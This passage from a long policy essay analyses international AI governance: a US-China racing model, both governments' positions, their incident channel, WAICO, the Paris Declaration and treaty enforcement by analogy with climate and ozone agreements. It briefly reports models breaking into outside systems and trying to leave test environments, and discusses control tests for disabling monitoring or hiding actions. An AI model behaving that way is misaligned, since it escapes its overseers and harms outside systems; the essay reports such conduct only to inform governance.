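At a risk of 2%, each country does better to continue whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue, and each ends up with −3 when it could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 5%, each country does better to restrain itself as long as its rival does the same. The race is then a coordination problem, in which neither side wants to cheat but each needs to know that the other won't.

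Racing can persist even then. At a risk of 5%, a country that holds back gains 1.5 points if its rival also holds back (6 instead of 4.5) and loses 6.5 points if its rival continues (−14.5 instead of −8). It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will too. Inspections could provide some of that confidence.

Each government also has to guess what the other believes. A government that puts the risk at 5% should still race if it thinks its rival puts the risk at 2%, because the rival will continue in any case. A public admission of danger can therefore be useful even without a treaty. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). She thought that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could create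 political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Real governments choose repeatedly, so each can restrain itself a little, watch its rival and respond. This makes cooperation easier if violations are visible. But the companies that build AI would collect much of the gain from winning, while people everywhere would bear the loss from a catastrophe. A government that listens mainly to those companies will act as if L were smaller than it is.

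### The American position

US officials opposed international control of AI well before the incidents of 2026. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's approving commentary *Kratsios On AI*. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and urged free-market economies to form partnerships instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

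The incidents did not change this position. On September 23, 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The French government argued that AI is a matter of international security because it puts expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons within more people's reach. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism. Kratsios replied that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). He did not reject talks, but he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation).

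The day before, Trump had been blunter, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He also said "we have to be careful", so he did not deny the risk altogether. Two days later he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!"

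Trump's main argument, which he has often made, is that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States. In the model, this means a large W and a heavy penalty for falling behind. This is a good argument against rules that bind only American companies. It works against an agreement that also binds China only if China would cheat undetected, which depends on verification.

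The innovation argument is that restrictions would stifle the growth of AI, which Trump expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. This is a reasonable objection to a licensing system or a low compute threshold. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report serious incidents, which would take some staff time and perhaps embarrass the developer.

Trump's distrust of the UN extends to its scientists. He said that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the remark to a 2018 UN report on the dangers of warming beyond 1.5°C, which described growing damage but did not predict that everyone would die. Trump's remark suggests that a better scientific assessment from the UN would not persuade him.

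The Department of Justice can prosecute a company after it has broken a law, but it usually cannot reach a developer in China, and prosecution cannot recall a model that has already spread.

In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor correspondent described the White House and its allies as isolated in wanting to accelerate AI without government ground rules. They are less isolated on the narrower question of who should write the rules. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that people must stay in control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself.

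### The Chinese position

Trump added in his post that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". Chinese officials have taken a different position in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) summarized their position as not objecting to international oversight within the UN framework. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. Hours after the post, Xi stood next to Trump at the White House and said AI must remain "always under human control".

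Chinese officials have repeated the same few points. On September 15, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no single country or company could solve the problem, according to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. He wanted a global framework based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel, and faster work on safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. At the Security Council a week later, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that people must make the final decision when armed forces use AI.

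Fu gave fairness as the main reason. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports his view that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that every country has the right to choose its own suppliers. He also argued that exclusive groups would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would itself endanger security. On November 24 he told the Council that governments should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and building technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

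Others at the September meeting supported parts of this argument. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open Chinese model. His account is good evidence that open models help defenders, although attackers can download them too.

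Critics see self-interest in China's position. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that the talk of human control lets the Chinese government present itself as the responsible party. The Chinese government was also asking the United States to loosen its chip controls, the most obvious target of Fu's complaint about barriers. Chinese companies compete largely by getting people around the world to adopt cheap, open models, so a slowdown at the frontier would hurt them less than the leading American companies and give them time to catch up. If the framework needs consensus, China can also veto anything in it.

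The critics may be right about these motives even if the Chinese government is sincere, because a country in second place can fear losing control of AI and still prefer the rules that hurt its rival more. A better test of its sincerity is what it would accept for its own developers. In their statements, Guo and Fu support safeguards and cooperation, but neither offers to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers or to limit training. As long as the United States refuses a global body, China does not have to say whether it would open its laboratories to one.

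In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development worldwide, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's two aims are compatible in theory, since a larger lead would give American companies more time for safety. But each new restriction gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt that an agreement on pacing would treat them fairly.

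### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

The two governments have been more willing to talk in private than their speeches suggest. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before the summit and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. (It was apparently not counting Geneva.)

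Late the next day the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel on September 26 and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

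The White House also said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. This could confuse later negotiations, because the proposals to ban superintelligence are not about AI in general.

Trump's and Xi's governments discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on November 19, where they reportedly reached an understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions. The understanding appears to rest on officials' remarks.

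| Commitment | Basis | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet | Whether either side must act on what they discuss |
| Channel for AI incidents | Fact sheet and announcements by both governments | What counts as an incident and what each side must disclose |
| Military crisis communications | Announcements by both governments | The arrangements themselves, which officials are still working on |
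| People involved in military decisions | Officials' reported remarks | Which decisions it covers and what "involved" means |

The military understanding would be useful if it kept either country from letting a model launch an attack by itself, but neither country seems to have given up much to reach it. Fu had publicly supported human control of such decisions two months earlier. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, activists in Geneva accused the United States of helping to block stronger language on autonomous weapons. The understanding also would not address the kind of failure seen in the summer of 2026, when models that nobody had given a military task broke into outside systems during tests.

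The incident channel addresses that problem more directly, but the two governments can share only what they know, which for now depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. They have also not said what would oblige them to use the channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem with a one-sentence promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. A similar promise for AI could cover any agent that enters a computer system in the other country without permission.

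Communication channels between the two countries have also failed when relations were bad. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI incident might well happen during such a crisis, when both sides would have the most reason to suspect an attack.

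### The Senate, the companies and the midterms

Even an American president who wanted a global treaty would struggle to win the necessary two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. In December 2012, a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed in the Senate with 61 votes for and 38 against. The law that carried out the North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate by the same margin in 1993 because it needed only a majority in each house. Congress could approve an AI agreement the same way, as a congressional-executive agreement.

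A president can also make some agreements without a Senate vote, such as the June 1963 agreement to set up the first hotline between the White House and the Kremlin. But an agreement that depends on one president may not outlast him. Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and Trump has since taken the United States out of it twice.

Acting alone also gives a president no new power over companies. A president can start an incident channel without Congress, but not an inspection agency. The government would need a law to enforce an AI agreement that required developers to report incidents or admit inspectors. Congress passed such a law for chemical weapons inspections in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the treaty. The federal rule on reporting large AI training runs rested on an executive order and ended when Trump revoked that order.

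American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and a limit on training would make some of that investment worth less. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favor strict AI regulation. Two years earlier Brockman had co-written the proposal for an agency like the IAEA. A company can consistently want one international rule and no patchwork of state laws, but defeating candidates who support regulation makes the international rule less likely too.

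The industry is divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He added that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again, which weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify them and a global alert system. Roytburg noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not share their view, and that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the demands for testing and verification. Trump has also consulted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which earns money from new data centers.

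The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. When they take control in January 2027, they will be able to hold hearings, summon company executives and pass bills. Trump can veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The House has no vote on treaties, and in the Senate the Democrats will need many Republicans to reach the 67 votes a treaty requires. Only a president can negotiate a treaty and submit it to the Senate, so the new Congress cannot bring the United States into one against Trump's will.

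Congress may be able to do more through domestic law. If it required developers to report serious incidents to the government, officials would have information to send through the channel to China. The requirement might attract Republican votes if its supporters presented it as a matter of national security, and Trump might sign it as part of a larger bill. If he doesn't, the next opening could be January 2029, when his term ends. Time horizons will have grown more than a hundredfold by then if METR's latest trend continues.

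China has no comparable obstacle at home, because the Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies treaties and does not defy the leadership. This lack of opposition also makes Chinese promises harder to check, since China has no independent legislature, press or courts to expose a violation.

### Would a deal between two powers be enough?

A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers and avoid the delays of negotiating among nearly 200 countries. The two governments agreed on their incident channel within about a week of Bessent's proposal, whereas the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have not produced a treaty. Solving the coordination problem described earlier depends most on whether the two leading rivals trust each other to show restraint, and only they can establish that trust.

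Such a deal between the United States and China would leave gaps. The Australian government, whose database an OpenAI agent entered, has no part in the channel. Inspectors tracking new chips would need access to factories in Taiwan. Neither country can arrange that without the Taiwanese authorities, whom the Chinese government does not recognize. A third country could also build a frontier model while the two powers held back.

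The nuclear powers ran into this last problem. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range ground-launched missiles. China was not a party and built many such missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian violations, but Trump also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

On other occasions, an understanding between two powers led to a wider treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won changes, including the promise of disarmament negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature the following July. In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' climate targets, which made it much easier for other governments to agree in Paris thirteen months later. In both cases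 the two powers brought their understanding to a forum where others could join and amend it.

Trump and Xi have not yet opened the incident channel to other countries. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that the White House would rather keep it bilateral, and an arrangement that gives the two governments early warnings could reduce their interest in a wider one. But opening the channel would not require the United States to accept a global regulator. The two governments could publish a definition of an AI incident and invite any country to use the same reporting form, as Bengio suggested when he asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. A government in Australia's position would then at least know what it could expect to hear from Washington, and how soon.

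## Universal bodies, small coalitions and who gets a say

An incident channel between the United States and China leaves some 190 other governments dependent on what those two choose to tell them. In 2026 governments tried three ways of including more countries: a UN forum open to every state, a treaty organization sponsored by China, and a voluntary declaration by a few governments and companies. Only the declaration, which has the fewest participants, contains specific requests of AI developers.

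### What each extra member adds and costs

A rule is harder to escape when many countries adopt it. If every country required safety tests, a developer could not avoid them by moving its data center abroad. Wide membership also brings legitimacy, meaning that governments accept a rule as rightful even when they dislike it, partly because they helped write it.

But each additional government can object. If all n governments must accept a text, and each has an independent 99% chance of accepting it, the chance of agreement is 0.99^n, or 91% for nine governments, 68% for 38 and 14% for 193. Real governments persuade one another and trade concessions, so these figures are not forecasts, but large groups tend to agree late or on very little.

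A small group can also start alone and grow. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 members in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166. Latecomers had to accept rules that others had written, and China negotiated for fifteen years before joining. An AI coalition that started without China would need it to join much sooner than that.

| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | Paris Declaration |
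|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Open to all 193 UN members | 38 founding members, mostly developing countries | Nine governments and nine companies |
| United States and China | Both are UN members | China only | Neither, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed |
| How it decides | It makes no rules | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Each signatory agrees for itself |
| Safety content | Discussion | One of four general purposes | Testing, disclosure, shutdown and incident reports |
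| Offer to poorer countries | A fund and a training network | Training, technology and open models | Easier access to test methods and results |

### The UN forum and a one-year deadline

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution as the UN's scientific panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a network for building AI skills, a child safety pledge and an initiative on environmental transparency there (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), but none of these is about loss of control.

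The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Magliveras wrote in August that the UN's AI initiatives could not lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty. A month later, Singapore raised the idea of a treaty but did not present a draft.

Guterres called for faster action on November 23, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight. He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses would add a lot of evidence, because an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails may reveal the same fault as one that succeeds.

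He did not define the framework, and a Secretary-General cannot open negotiations himself. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline, so his successor will have to decide whether to press for the framework.

A General Assembly resolution is the most realistic way to meet the deadline, since it needs a vote but no ratification. The Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by vote, over American opposition. A resolution could define a serious AI incident and ask each government to name an office to receive reports. But the United States could ignore it, and the UN would still have no right to inspect an American developer, so a resolution would fall well short of the oversight Guterres asked for.

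### WAICO's mandate

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, and that no country had publicly announced before then that it would join. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. WAICO had 38 founding members by November 9, according to Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry.

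Magliveras went through the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all;
- to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment;
- to narrow the gap in access between countries;
- to address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy systems.

WAICO is limited to civilian AI. It will match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, help members build skills, support open-source projects and coordinate "governance rules and technical standards". These could include safety standards, but the agreement does not task WAICO with testing models, inspecting developers or collecting incident reports.

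All members sit on its Council, which meets in plenary once a year and has a quorum of two-thirds. The Council seeks consensus first and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those voting, a kind of rule the climate conferences have never managed to adopt. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China would therefore have no formal veto, though it would have a lot of influence as host and sponsor.

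Members will pay according to the Universal Postal Union's cost-sharing classes, and the Council may adjust for a country's wealth. Companies and individuals may also contribute money, as long as it does not distort WAICO's purposes, so a Chinese AI developer could help pay for the body that coordinates its customers' standards.

China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, Xinhua reported, so it needs only two more ratifications to take effect.

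SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members. Together they have nearly half the world's land and people, by a Chinese estimate, but most have limited technical capabilities. WAICO appeals to them because it offers practical help. China has outlined plans for about 5,000 training places, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Shared equally among 38 members, that would be about 130 each. China plans to offer the places through regional groups such as the African Union, which would spread them more thinly.

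China's open models may matter more than the training. Just before the signing, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model near the frontier that anyone can download and modify. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026), Veronika Blablová wrote that WAICO mostly groups together work that China already does with individual countries. She expected Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents.

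If she is right, WAICO's effect on safety will depend on how safe those models are. Blablová noted studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their rules than comparable Western ones. WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests, but its members would first have to decide to.

### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, leaders of nine countries and heads of nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

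The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misalignment and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public repository that could hold test methods and results. Governments recognized that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

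Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, which covers the setting of the summer's incidents. The promise does not cover stolen or downloaded copies, and the mechanisms help only if someone notices that a shutdown is needed.

The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories are "committed" to reporting in general, but only "recognize the value" of agreeing on categories and sharing timely information. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration creates no new body and sets no deadlines.

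Unusually, two leading American developers signed it while their government stayed out. Companies can therefore give a coalition some reach into a country that rejects global governance. But they can leave more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and their home government may forbid them to share what they promised. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. India and Germany did not sign either, although Germany had signed the Call for Control in September.

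None of the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists signed in Paris. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory, and no Latin American country took part. Nine governments could agree on more than the whole UN could, but most of the people the agreement is supposed to protect were not represented.

### What countries without frontier laboratories want

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua, participants there proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, which governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide jointly. The summit's Call to Action also included a request for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries.

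These countries have good reason not to rely on foreign suppliers. Blablová wrote that the United States briefly required export licenses for foreign access to Anthropic's models. Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download their models. Either government could cut off a hospital or ministry that had built its services on these models.

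The other demand is for influence. Guterres endorsed it in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing, when he said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

A safety agreement might work without these countries for a while. Chip exporters could refuse to supply governments that rejected inspections, as Belfield proposed. But this threat would weaken as China made more advanced chips of its own, and it would give a country that already had the chips no reason to report a hidden data center. WAICO already offers developing countries technology without inspections, so a coalition that only imposes duties on them will find it hard to compete.

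Regional pools of chips could be part of a better offer. At 2025 prices, the chips for a pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100s would cost about $31 million. The chips for ten pools would cost about $310 million, a tiny fraction of what American companies spend on data centers each year. Each pool could serve universities and hospitals or be used to adapt models to local languages, but it would be too small to train a frontier model by today's methods. In return, the host countries could register the chips and let inspectors read the usage records.

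The chip pools would become more dangerous as better algorithms made it possible to train more capable models on them. Inspection should therefore be a condition from the start, when the chips pose little risk and countries have the most to gain by accepting it.

Giving every country an equal vote is harder to justify than giving every country chips. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, and many governments do not let their citizens choose them. Allocating votes by computing power would be worse, because it would put the United States and China in charge of rules meant to restrain their own companies.

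The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the states with large data centers and the states without them. Neither group could impose rules on the other, although the states with data centers could still block a limit they disliked.

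### Whose values should AI follow?

A model can be aligned with bad intentions as well as good ones. It could help a government censor critics as reliably as it helps a hospital treat patients. Governments that agree to keep AI under human control may therefore disagree about who should control it.

According to Chatham House, human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 restrict chatbot content related to the "subversion of state power". The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts this state-driven approach to the internet with an American one that defers to companies and a European one that puts more weight on individual rights.

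Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, worries about WAICO for this reason. He told CEIAS that China wants to make state control of information a normal alternative to systems based on human rights. He argued that China can do this gradually, because institutions that train officials and set standards shape what people come to regard as good practice. WAICO's respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity" somewhat supports his fear. Under the same principle, American companies could not decide what people in Kenya or Indonesia may ask a chatbot, which many governments would consider fair.

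An institution that dealt only with catastrophes could avoid much of this dispute. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) argues that governments can cooperate in specific domains without first agreeing on broad principles. The report analyzes 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO, so part of this evidence comes from governments that already had a lot in common. The Chernobyl convention is better evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it despite disagreeing about much else.

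The institution would still have to make value judgments to define a catastrophe. Some people would include a dictatorship that used obedient AI to make itself permanent, but a government that relies on AI surveillance would not agree. Members would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A country with few doctors might accept more risk from a medical model than a rich country would, and a single limit would favor one of them.

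Even tests of control can involve a political choice. Suppose a ministry orders a model to track dissidents and the model refuses because its developer trained it to. To record the refusal as a failure or a success of control, an inspector has to side with either the ministry or the developer.

Inspectors could leave out such cases and test only for behavior that every member considers a failure, such as breaking into outside systems, disabling monitoring or hiding actions from the people in charge. China, the United States and the EU could all accept that list. But these tests would not protect citizens from their own governments, and better methods of control might make an oppressive government's AI more useful to it. Human rights law and national courts, which are weakest under the most oppressive governments, would have to deal with that danger.

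### Many institutions, none in charge

The Carnegie Endowment predicted in March 2024 that a regime complex would govern AI rather than a single body. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no authority over one another. Climate policy already works this way, through the UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, the IPCC, development banks and networks of cities. The prediction has held up well, since by December 2026 AI had a scientific panel, a UN forum, WAICO, the Paris Declaration, a network of testing institutes, a European convention and a channel between two rivals.

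This arrangement lets governments experiment without waiting for everyone. The Paris signatories can find out whether a shared repository of test results is useful, and others can then decide whether to copy it. Membership can also suit the task, with companies taking part where their technical knowledge matters and every state taking part where the subject is access.

Overlap also helps catch errors. If two testers each miss a fault 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. Testers who share methods are more likely to miss the same faults, so the Paris framework should let them use their own methods too.

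Because no one is in charge, some dangers may fall outside every institution's mandate. The UN panel and WAICO are confined to civilian AI, the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defense, and the Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. None of them would cover a military hacking agent that escaped its operators, though the United States and China could choose to discuss it through their channel.

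Governments can also forum-shop, taking an issue to whichever institution suits them best. A government that did not want outsiders testing its developers could point to its membership of WAICO as proof that it takes AI governance seriously. The Carnegie Endowment warned that rivals such as the United States and China are especially likely to set up competing bodies, and cited cyberspace as an example of how badly this can fragment the rules.

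Forum shopping sometimes produces stricter rules. In October 1996, after consensus talks had failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside those talks. They signed a treaty fourteen months later, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did. Many countries gave up landmines anyway, but a ban on dangerous AI training would achieve far less without the United States and China, which do most of it.

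The camps overlap somewhat. According to EU Monitor, Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, along with the United States and Britain. It later joined WAICO. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO, belongs to the network of testing institutes and signed the Call for Control. It could ask WAICO's Council to adopt whatever definition of an AI incident the Paris signatories settle on. The proposal could pass with two-thirds of the votes even if China objected, but other members would probably learn little about Chinese models from a reporting rule that China had opposed.

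## Enforcement: rewards, penalties and withdrawal

A government that dislikes an AI rule can refuse to join the agreement, join and cheat, or join and later leave. No world police force can stop it, so the member countries have to make obeying the rule more attractive than breaking it. Most of the ways they can do this work better against small trading countries than against the United States and China.

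### Why states leave the cost to others

Even when everyone would benefit from a rule, each country does best if the others bear its cost. The American economist William Nordhaus put numbers on this problem for climate change. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, supposed that a ton of carbon dioxide does damage worth γ worldwide, and that a country suffers a share of it equal to θ, its share of the world economy. A selfish country would tax a ton at only θγ. The average tax, weighted by the size of each economy, is then

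γ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

With ten equal countries, the sum in brackets is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the world does a tenth of what it should. For real economies, the sum is about 0.12.

The same reasoning applies to an AI accident that harms the whole world. The government of a country with a quarter of the world economy would count roughly a quarter of the damage when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

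A treaty doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride, because the larger the coalition, the more each member has to do and the more reason it has to leave. In Nordhaus's model with identical countries and no penalties, only coalitions of two or three countries were stable. Penalties have a similar problem. Most of them also hurt the country that imposes them, so each member would rather let another country do it.

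### Publicity and lost benefits

The easiest penalty to impose is publishing the violation. This worked on Thailand's aviation regulator because other countries acted on what ICAO published. Publicity did little when President Trump decided in January 2026 to leave the UN climate convention. The convention's executive secretary, Simon Stiell, warned that leaving would harm American jobs and living standards, according to UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). The US government still sent its formal notice seven weeks later. Publicizing AI violations may affect developers more than governments, since a company can lose customers and staff.

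An organization can also withhold benefits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period and could not sell emission permits until it was back in compliance. But a country could avoid these penalties by not accepting a target for the next period. An AI body could withhold technical help or access to chips, but withholding warnings about AI incidents would make an accident more likely for everyone.

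### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had a stronger penalty. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. Most members also had to ban imports of refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose its foreign supply at once, while members could phase CFCs out over several years. The original text, given in UNEP's *Article 4*, let members exempt a non-member that kept to the limits and supplied data to prove it.

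South Korea shows how the threat worked. Its factories supplied 52% of the CFCs it used in 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards. Under the protocol, members were to consider banning goods made with CFCs even if the goods contained none. This threat helped bring South Korea into the protocol in 1992, a year before the protocol's experts advised against such a ban because traces of CFCs in finished goods were too expensive or impossible to detect.

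Trade restrictions alone did not persuade most developing countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Few besides Mexico joined until 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. India and China had made such help a condition of joining. The fund had $240 million for its first three years, a third of it for those two countries. Once they joined, outsiders had few places left to trade, and by 1997 the protocol had 163 members. The OECD could not separate the effect of the money from that of the trade rules. Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade rules were mainly meant to attract members or to keep factories from moving abroad.

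Treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023). The distinction between CFCs and goods made with them matters for AI because customs officers can identify a chip, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished program which model helped write it. Trager and colleagues proposed an import ban on goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. That ban would run into the problem that the Montreal Protocol's experts found in 1993 with goods made with CFCs.

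### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty that avoids this problem, a tariff on everything that members import from outsiders. He tested it in a computer model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region decides whether to join a club whose members must charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide. Outsiders set their own price. Each region considers only its own income, after accounting for the cost of cutting emissions, climate damage and tariffs. A club is stable if no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

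The table shows the choice facing the United States if all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 a ton. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. He also ran one set of simulations that started with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under Kyoto and imposed no penalties. The coalition fell apart every time. In a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), he said, "There were no penalties for dropping out."

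| Carbon price per ton | Tariff needed |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% brings in all or nearly all regions |
| $50 | 5% achieves more than 90% of the possible benefit |
| $100 | Even 10% does not bring everyone in |

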